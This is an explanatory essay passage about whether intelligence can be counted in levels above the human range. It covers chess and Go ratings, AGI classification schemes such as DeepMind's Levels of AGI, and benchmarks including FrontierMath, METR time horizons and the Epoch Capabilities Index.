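Strong players make fewer random mistakes, so a small advantage decides more of their games. The same advantage in handicap stones is therefore worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones. DeepMind also cautioned that its three-stone advantage was measured in games between programs and might not carry over to games against people.

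### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people exaggerate the difference between a village idiot and Einstein. He thinks the two would be almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, AI might spend decades below the human range and then pass from the dullest human to the cleverest very quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander found this convincing when he first heard it, but in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* he describes how work by Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, suggested otherwise.

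AI Impacts (2020) compiled how long programs took to cross the human range in several tasks, including identifying objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For the strategy game StarCraft, the end point is superhuman in Korzekwa (2020) but only high professional level in AI Impacts' summary.

| Task | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
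| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional or superhuman | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

Chess programs didn't suddenly start improving faster when they passed the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a home chess computer rated 1631 in 1984 and puts programs ahead of people by 2005, a gain of about 1,200 points in 21 years, or three and a half years per 200 points. According to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, the best engine on CCRL's list then rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, or about five years per 200 points. The slowdown may not be real, since CCRL adjusts for computer speed and so leaves out much of the benefit of better hardware.

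But the human range in these games includes people who have barely learned the rules, and Yudkowsky was comparing brains rather than years of practice. If everyone had the same long training in chess, the range would be much narrower. The best evidence on this comes from serious players. In July 2015, about 10,400 active players had FIDE ratings of 2200 or more, and Carlsen had 2853. Even among these players, the range was more than three levels wide, and programs improving at their 1984 to 2005 pace would have needed about eleven years to cross it. Some of that spread must still come from differences in practice, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

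Go shows that a program can also cross the upper part of the human range quickly. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone needed four handicap stones to beat a former top professional. Four years later AlphaGo beat Ke Jie without a handicap. Earlier programs had improved gradually, and the jump came with a new method that used large neural networks.

On balance, human ratings in chess and Go span a wide range, wider than the known range above the best humans. This counts against the prediction that machines must pass quickly through the human range once they reach it. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's picture of brains, because a mouse can't play chess, so ratings can't be used to compare the gap between a mouse and a person with the gap between two people.

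### Draws and perfect play

Suppose one engine wins three games for every one it loses, and no game ends in a draw. It scores 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. If the two engines instead draw 90% of their games, with the same ratio of wins to losses, the stronger engine scores 52.5% and its lead shrinks to 17 points. Draws are common among the best engines. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a forum thread, the engines ranked fifth to tenth drew between 61% and 67% of their games.

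More time to think makes the problem worse, because both sides make fewer mistakes. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 521 points between versions 8 and 18 when each side had about eight seconds for the game, but only 356 when each had nearly two and a half minutes. The same progress amounts to 2.6 levels in the faster games and 1.8 in the slower ones. Stockfish's developers say version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, although it wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses.

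Some testers leave out draws when they rate chess engines. A participant in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* says that gains in such ratings don't shrink when engines have more time. In one list in the thread, Stockfish 13 has 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Leaving out draws widens the rating gaps between the top engines, but it discards information, since a player who can draw against a stronger opponent is better than one who can't.

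Neither method removes the limit the game sets. Two careful children always draw at noughts and crosses, so no mind could be a level above them at it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that draughts, too, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Most experts expect the same of chess, though nobody has proved it. If Stockfish is already close to perfect play, a machine that understood chess far more deeply could be rated only a little higher. The number of levels above us in a game therefore depends on how much is left to discover in it, as well as on the players.

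### Weak players that beat champions

Ratings rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This property, called transitivity, is missing from rock, paper, scissors, and chess comes close to having it, though perhaps not perfectly. In *CEGT (2013)*, another forum thread, the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman remarked that the top engines' results against one another did not seem to match their places on the lists.

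Go produced a more striking exception in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat their program. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

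KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat Wang's program, and Wang's program beats KataGo. No rating system that gives each player a single number can predict all four results. A later group tried several ways of protecting KataGo, including training it against such attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat it.

KataGo's rating still predicts its results well against people who play normal Go. A rating summarises how a player does against the opponents in the pool, and nobody in the pool was looking for this weakness. More games against the usual opponents wouldn't reveal it. A machine might play several levels above us against every opponent it has faced so far and still lose to a person who finds the right trick.

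### Intelligence has no opponent

People can count levels in chess because every game has a result that no judge needs to interpret. Most intellectual work has no such result. Two biologists who study the same disease aren't playing against each other, and there may be no fact about which of them won. Debates and negotiations do have opponents, but the winner of a debate can still be wrong.

The rules of chess determine who wins, so nobody has to understand Stockfish's moves to know that it has won. Where no such rules exist, one substitute is to have people choose the better of two answers and compute ratings from their choices. But these judges can only reward the differences they notice. If one machine gave a correct proof and another gave a proof with an error no human could find, the two might get the same rating.

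The opponent can also be replaced with a set of problems that have definite answers, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index for AI systems. But that brings back the question of how to weight the problems, which would arise even for a collection of games. Stockfish is about four levels above the best human at chess but can't play Go at all, and we can't use its chess rating to decide how much either game should count.

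## How do AI researchers divide systems into levels?

A chess rating covers one game, but companies and governments want to know how capable an AI system is at mental work in general. Since 2023, researchers have published several schemes that sort systems into levels. Some compare a system's performance with people's, while others grade systems by the roles they can fill, the range of tasks they can do or the difficulty of the problems they can solve.

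### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most mental tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides progress toward AGI into levels of performance. It also separates narrow systems, which do one clearly defined kind of task, from general ones, which do a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new skills.

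| Level | Performance | SDs above the average skilled adult | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | 0 | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | 1.3 | Grammarly |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | 2.3 | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
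| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Above the best human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The third column converts the percentiles to standard deviations (SDs), assuming that skill follows a bell curve. The levels are clearly ordered but not evenly spaced. Competent covers 1.3 SDs and Expert covers 1.0. If a million people have a skill, the best of them is about 4.8 SDs above the average, so Virtuoso covers about 2.4 SDs, slightly more than Competent and Expert combined. The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renames Virtuoso "Exceptional" and keeps the rest of the scheme largely the same.

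The Superhuman level, Level 5, has no upper limit and no divisions. A chess program that only just beat Magnus Carlsen would be at the same level as Stockfish, which is about four 200-point levels above him. Morris and colleagues also include abilities that no human has, such as talking with animals, because a system with such an ability automatically outperforms everyone. Google DeepMind discussed this level in its later report, From AGI to ASI.

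Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the average in their scheme is higher than the average for all adults. They would judge a system's written English, for example, against people who are literate and fluent in English. The gap between the two averages is small for everyday skills but large for rare ones, so a chess program at the Competent level is already far above the average adult.

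A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made it an Emerging AGI. They didn't set a list of tasks or decide what share counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high but probably below 100%.

Suppose the list had 100 tasks and a system had to reach a level on 90 of them to be rated at that level. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 90 tasks would be Competent. Another that beat every human on 89 tasks and fell just short of the median on the other 11 would be Emerging. A small improvement on one task would change its label to Competent, though its abilities would hardly have changed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes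 the Levels of AGI as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional.

Defining levels with more exact thresholds doesn't make them real steps in capability. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attaches numerical conditions to five levels. For the middle level, "Self-Improving AI", one condition is that the system's capability keeps rising with the resources it uses for at least seven days in a row, in at least one field. A system that improves for six days and then stops doesn't qualify, even though the seventh day doesn't mark any special change in the system. The thresholds for each field can also be tightened over time, so a system could lose a level without getting any worse.

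### Roles, autonomy and generality

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on five levels of AI that OpenAI had presented to its staff. In ascending order, they are chatbots; "reasoners", which solve problems as well as a highly educated person; agents, which act on a user's behalf; innovators, which help with invention; and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI believed at the time that it was at the first level and close to the second.

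These levels describe jobs, and a system might be able to do a higher job without being able to do a lower one. A program could find new theorems, which would make it an innovator, but be unable to book a flight as an agent would. The top level is also ambiguous, because a thousand copies of an ordinary agent might run a company together even if no copy was more intelligent than a human employee. This would be Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which outperforms one person by having many members. The five levels have no measured distances between them, and the boundaries are doubtful too, since an agent that works unaided for an hour can gradually become one that works for a day and then a month.

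Morris and colleagues grade an AI system's role separately from its ability. Their six levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest, are no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an independent agent. Greater ability makes more of these roles possible, but people choose which one to use. A superhuman system used only to check spelling is at the tool level. The level of autonomy therefore describes how a person uses a machine, and it can fall even if the machine doesn't change.

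Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each AI agent four separate grades instead of a single rank. The grades cover autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They profile AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 with access to tools. Comparing AlphaGo with ChatGPT-3.5 shows why generality needs its own scale. AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go but can do nothing else, while ChatGPT-3.5 can attempt almost any written task but does many of them badly.

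Two systems can be ranked by generality when one can do everything the other can and more. AlphaGo and the Waymo car can't be ranked this way, because neither can do the other's task. Counting the tasks each system can do would give it a number, but that number depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Translation could count as one task, or as a separate task for every pair of languages.

Researchers also mean different things by "generality". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight meanings, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its goals and how well it handles data unlike its training data. Two of the meanings can easily conflict. If one system does 500 built-in tasks but can't learn more, and another does only 50 but can learn any task, the first is more general by the number of tasks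 it can do now, and the second is more general by its ability to learn.

### Two schemes based on human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built over decades from factor analyses of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and they describe tasks for testing it. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

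| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. It does better on seven abilities and the same on storing memories, retrieving them and speed, so it would lead under any positive weights, though the size of its lead depends on them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but nobody has shown that a point for speed and a point for reasoning represent equal amounts of ability.

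GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it is a little over half as intelligent as an educated adult. A person who suddenly lost the ability to form new memories would lose at most ten points and could still score 90%. But they would be unable to do most jobs, because they would forget each morning what they had learned the day before.

The score stops at 100%. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10% for mathematics. A machine far above every human in all ten abilities would score no higher than one that just matched an educated adult. The ceiling also affects comparisons with systems that score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that current AI systems are far smarter than well-educated people on some specific tasks. But an adult with full marks in all ten abilities matches or beats GPT-5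 in every ability on this scale, because the scale leaves out everything GPT-5 does better.

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties, such as perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the total.

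Under the framework, researchers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of the sample that each system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall total, so nobody has to choose weights for the faculties. The paper illustrates the method with profiles of invented systems.

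Like an IQ test, this framework can't distinguish between two systems that both beat everyone in the sample. A system that beats the whole sample may also do worse than many people outside it. If a sample of 1,000 people represents its population well, we should expect about one in 1,001 people outside it to do better than its best member. Among a billion educated adults, that is about a million people.

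Burnell and colleagues therefore add that a system with such results would need further study. They consider requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Instead, their strongest example in the text is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, or 2.3 standard deviations above the average on a bell curve.

The raw results could contain more information than the percentiles. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an item response model might provide better scores for each faculty. If the tasks were hard enough, such a model could place one machine above another even when both were above every person in the sample, a difference that percentiles would not show.

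### Rating tasks instead of systems

A scheme can avoid capping its levels at human ability by starting with the tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A question gets 0 on a scale if it makes no such demand, 1 to 4 for increasing demands, and 5+ for anything higher. Their collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

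One example is a well-known psychological test in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as long as the question doesn't demand a higher level on any other scale. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

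Each level has a written description and three example questions. Five people agreed on ratings for a sample of questions. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, and it then rated all 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues measured the abilities of 15 language models but not of people, so their results don't show which level the average adult or the best expert reaches. To describe an ability of 5 as "above the human average", researchers would have to give the same questions to a representative group of people.

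The method has an advantage over IQ and Elo ratings because each system's measured ability depends only on its own answers, so it doesn't change when stronger systems appear. The scales also have no fixed top. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10 and above, without changing the lower levels.

Some of the models already had abilities above 5, but those numbers are less reliable than the ones in the middle because very few of the questions were that hard. When Zhou and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results, they added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed the model would always fail, and gave it half the total weight. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption and partly on the questions the model got wrong.

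Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, with 0 meaning no demand. But a ratio scale also needs equal distances between levels, and their curves can't establish those any better than the Rasch model can, because both have the same logistic form. On their Volume scale, the level is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for the task, so each extra level multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of minutes.

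A model's ability is also continuous and can lie anywhere between two whole-number levels. Its success falls gradually as the demand rises, though faster on some scales than on others.

Better evidence for the scales comes from predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from a question's ratings whether a given system would answer it correctly, then tested it on benchmarks left out of its training. Given one question the system had got right and one it had got wrong, the statistical model gave the first a higher chance of success about 75% of the time. A language model trained on the text of the questions scored 69%, and guessing would give 50%. The ratings therefore carry information about what makes questions hard for these systems. But for OpenAI's o1, the strongest system in the study, the two methods were almost equal, at 71% and 70%. Zhou and colleagues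 think this is partly because there were too few very hard questions, which are also the ones needed to compare minds above ours.

### One system, several verdicts

Researchers call a system's profile jagged when it is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. GPT-5 is a good test of the schemes because it gets full marks in mathematics but zero for storing memories in the Definition of AGI. Apart from GPT-5's score of 57%, the placements here are estimates based on each scheme's rules.

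| Scheme | Where GPT-5 falls |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Emerging, if full marks in an ability count as Competent and the ten abilities are the task list |
| OpenAI's five levels | Reasoner, or agent when it has tools |
| Degrees of generality | Towards the broad end |
| Definition of AGI | 57% |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Ten percentiles, with at least one probably below the human median |
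| ADeLe | 18 abilities, none for keeping new memories from one conversation to the next |

GPT-5 would still be at the lowest level of AGI because it gets full marks in only two of the ten abilities. It could easily be Competent or higher if the list were mostly written work and mathematics. It loses ten points in the Definition of AGI for failing to store memories, and this weakness might dominate its profile in the cognitive framework. The same weakness might never appear on ADeLe's separate text questions.

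*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports a similar disagreement about a more general claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under definitions based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns. Under an economic definition, the answer depended on whether AI could replace workers, and evidence on that was missing. A single author chose and applied the definitions, so another researcher might score some of them differently. But even researchers who agree on what a system can do can reach different verdicts, because the definitions measure different things.

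The schemes agree much more when one system is at least as good as another at everything. GPT-5 would rank at least as high as GPT-4 in every row of the table, although some schemes would put them at the same level and others far apart. A system better than the best humans at nearly everything would reach the top of the Levels of AGI and of both psychological schemes. A second system far better than the first would also be at the top. Only an open-ended scale such as ADeLe's, with questions hard enough for both, could show the gap between them.

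## What do tests show once AI systems pass the human range?

Researchers track AI progress from month to month with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that every system attempts. On a growing number of benchmarks, the best systems match or outperform human specialists. How far a benchmark can measure progress beyond that point depends on its unit. A percentage of problems solved can't go above 100. Measuring tasks by the hours they take a human avoids that limit, but it only works for tasks that humans can do.

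### A score that stops at 100%

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that specialists wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the most difficult problems. An AI system submits an answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks it.

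In July 2025 most leading systems scored 0% on Tier 4, and Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% as the best result. Scores then rose quickly, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and the announcement OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* record:

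| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% | Corrected |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A system that solved a faulty problem properly could have been marked wrong, so the early scores are probably a little too low. But even if the 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, o4-mini's three correct answers would be only about a tenth of the other 31, so the corrections explain little of the rise in scores.

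Epoch AI has published two of the 43 remaining problems and scores systems on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra's 98% therefore means 40 out of 41, or 97.6%, and even a far better successor could solve only one more. A system that could solve 95% of all problems of this kind would get at least 40 of these 41 right about 39% of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes such a system from one that could solve 99.9%.

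The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret. If most Tier 4 problems are about equally difficult, a small improvement in ability could take a system from solving few of them to solving nearly all.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time human experts typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. A task that takes an expert two hours counts as a two-hour task even if the system finishes it in five minutes.

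METR first times experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research. It then runs the system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the time horizon and α the steepness of the curve. This is the same kind of curve as in the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. In the simplest case, where α is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the formula becomes

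P = h ÷ (h + t)

A system with a two-hour horizon would then complete 89% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. By this measure, the best systems already surpass the people METR timed to set the standard. Lewis puts those people's horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning that they failed about half the tasks of that length.

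METR warns on the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks are long enough. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours, then in the simplest case above, a system with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 25. Doubling the horizon would then add only about four completed tasks, a difference that could easily be luck.

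Errors in the human times make this worse. Some tasks have long recorded times only because the people who tried them were slow, so a system that completes them seems to have done something harder than it has. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting such errors could lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

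METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts to spend weeks or months on each, and eventually there would be no human time to record. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If an average physicist would never have discovered it, the task has no length, and a system that could do it would have no place on the scale.

A time horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes.

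Equal differences in METR's time horizon are not necessarily equal differences in ability, even though hours have a true zero and equal intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If minutes measured ability, this one update would have added more ability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd and suggests counting doublings instead. People's times grow by a constant factor as problems get harder, so he thinks a steady improvement in ability could produce an exponentially growing horizon. His argument is plausible, but it relies on an intuition about how much better the new system is, and METR's data fit both ways of counting.

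### Joining many tests into one index

A benchmark is useful only until the best systems solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins older and newer benchmarks into one scale, so that a system from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark suits both. Each system m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is

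score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose an old system scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. If α is 1, the newer system is 2 units above the old one. On a hard benchmark, the newer system scores 12% and the latest system 50%, so the latest is another 2 units up, or 4 units above the old system, although those two share no benchmark. The newer system links them, as intermediate engines link Magnus Carlsen to Stockfish on a chess rating scale. Epoch AI estimates every system's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together from all the scores.

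Epoch AI set the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the 16-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would mean a horizon about nine times as long. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, the two measures agreed closely until METR ran out of hard enough tasks. Without such tasks, nobody can now check whether the relationship still holds.

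Epoch AI's index has no highest value, but it needs benchmarks that the best systems partly fail. In the index's formula, a perfect benchmark score corresponds to infinite capability, and near 100% a tiny change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. So Epoch AI can extend the scale only as long as people keep producing harder tests.

Epoch AI says a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the equal intervals come from the chosen curve, as they do in the Rasch model. In the example above, if the hard benchmark's curve were twice as steep as the easy one's, the same scores would put the latest system 3 units above the old one instead of 4. Epoch AI estimates the steepness from the data, but this requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, whether the questions are about chess or software. Without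 that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the systems.

Lewis also shows that the index adds little information beyond the order of the systems. Their ranks correlated with their scores at about 0.97. But rank is clearly a bad measure of progress, because a company could climb a hundred places by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

This matters for claims that AI progress is speeding up. Both the index and METR's time horizon began to rise faster in 2024. Around then, companies introduced systems that reason step by step before answering, and researchers introduced many benchmarks that require such reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's suite has a similar change, from short, simple actions to longer tasks. The apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from the tests,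 and if both measures share this flaw, neither confirms the other. Lewis calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, in simulations, its method reliably detects a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. This suggests that the method can handle random noise. But if the simulated scores follow the curve that the index assumes, the simulations can't test whether real benchmark scores follow that curve.

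The Epoch Capabilities Index also cannot measure how far GPT-6 Astra is from an average person. It links AI systems through the tests they share, and people's strengths differ from those of AI systems. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to add people to the index. Its analysis found that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI systems do the opposite, so a single number cannot place people above those systems on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

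The post therefore uses four scales of skill instead of one. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers also had to build in an assumption about how groups of people rank against one another. Where the model places people depends partly on that assumption.

### Problems that no human has solved

FrontierMath problems are limited to those whose writers know the answer. Unsolved problems remove this limit, as long as someone can recognise a correct solution. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used 68 conjectures from the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of these problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each had to be a problem whose solution would deserve a paper in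 a high-level journal if a human produced it.

A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The score is the number of problems it solves.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, in 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Over all its attempts, its success rate was ten out of ten on the first two problems and four out of ten on the other three. It made 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems and solved none. All these attempts cost more than $220,000.

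Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. They don't count towards any system's score, because a fair comparison requires the same budget and number of attempts for every system.

The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low. When an OpenAI system settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A system could therefore find a proof but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

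Solving such a problem does not necessarily put a system above every human, because an open problem is only one that nobody has solved yet, and some have received much less attention than others. A human mathematician with 72 hours would almost certainly score zero on the benchmark, and so would most of the great mathematicians of the past.

Testing AI systems on unsolved problems also introduces a selection effect. Suppose two mathematicians are equally able but have different strengths. If we remove every problem that the first has solved and give the rest to the second, the second will probably solve some of them and look superior. Unsolved problems are those left after humans have solved the ones that suit human minds, so a system with different strengths could solve several without being better at mathematics overall. To be better overall, it would also have to do as well as people on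 the problems they can solve.

Once a system has solved all 68 problems, researchers can choose harder ones or use tasks without a perfect score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions AlgoTune, which measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs. A system can pass the human result on such a task and continue to improve, and the gain in speed is a real ratio. However, AlgoTune measures only that one skill, and there may be a fastest possible program.

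### An IQ for machines

People have given AI systems IQ tests written for humans, because an IQ would place machines and people on one familiar scale. In April 2025 Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gave OpenAI's o3 an IQ of 136 on an online test from Mensa Norway, but only 116 on a test of the same kind whose questions had never been on the internet. The 20-point difference is more than one standard deviation, and the system may have learned from the public test, or from discussions of it, during training.

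The website AI IQ, which dates from May 2026, converts benchmark scores into IQs. Any such conversion requires deciding which score counts as an IQ of 100 and which as 130. Publishers of IQ tests determine this from a norm sample. Nobody has given the math benchmark FrontierMath to a representative sample of adults, and doing so would help little because nearly everyone would score zero. The conversion would then depend on a guess about how intelligent a person would have to be to solve the problems.

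Abilities that go together in people needn't go together in machines, so even if an AI system's score could be converted exactly to the human scale, it would not mean the same thing as a person's score. For example, a simple program can repeat millions of digits, while most people can repeat about seven after hearing them once, but this doesn't show that the program can reason.

Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step in the instructions first used each part. The best systems got about 40% right. Informal trials suggested that people could complete the task in well under half an hour, and a person who could solve research problems in mathematics would have no trouble with it.

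### Is there a general factor across AI systems?

A human norm doesn't fit machines, but machines could have a general factor of their own. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for one in 2024, using the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this pattern. Larger models scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Lewis likewise observes that the benchmarks behind the ECI correlate with one another much as human tests do, which makes a single index possible.

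In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the results better than one. The number of factors can depend on which models and tests researchers include.

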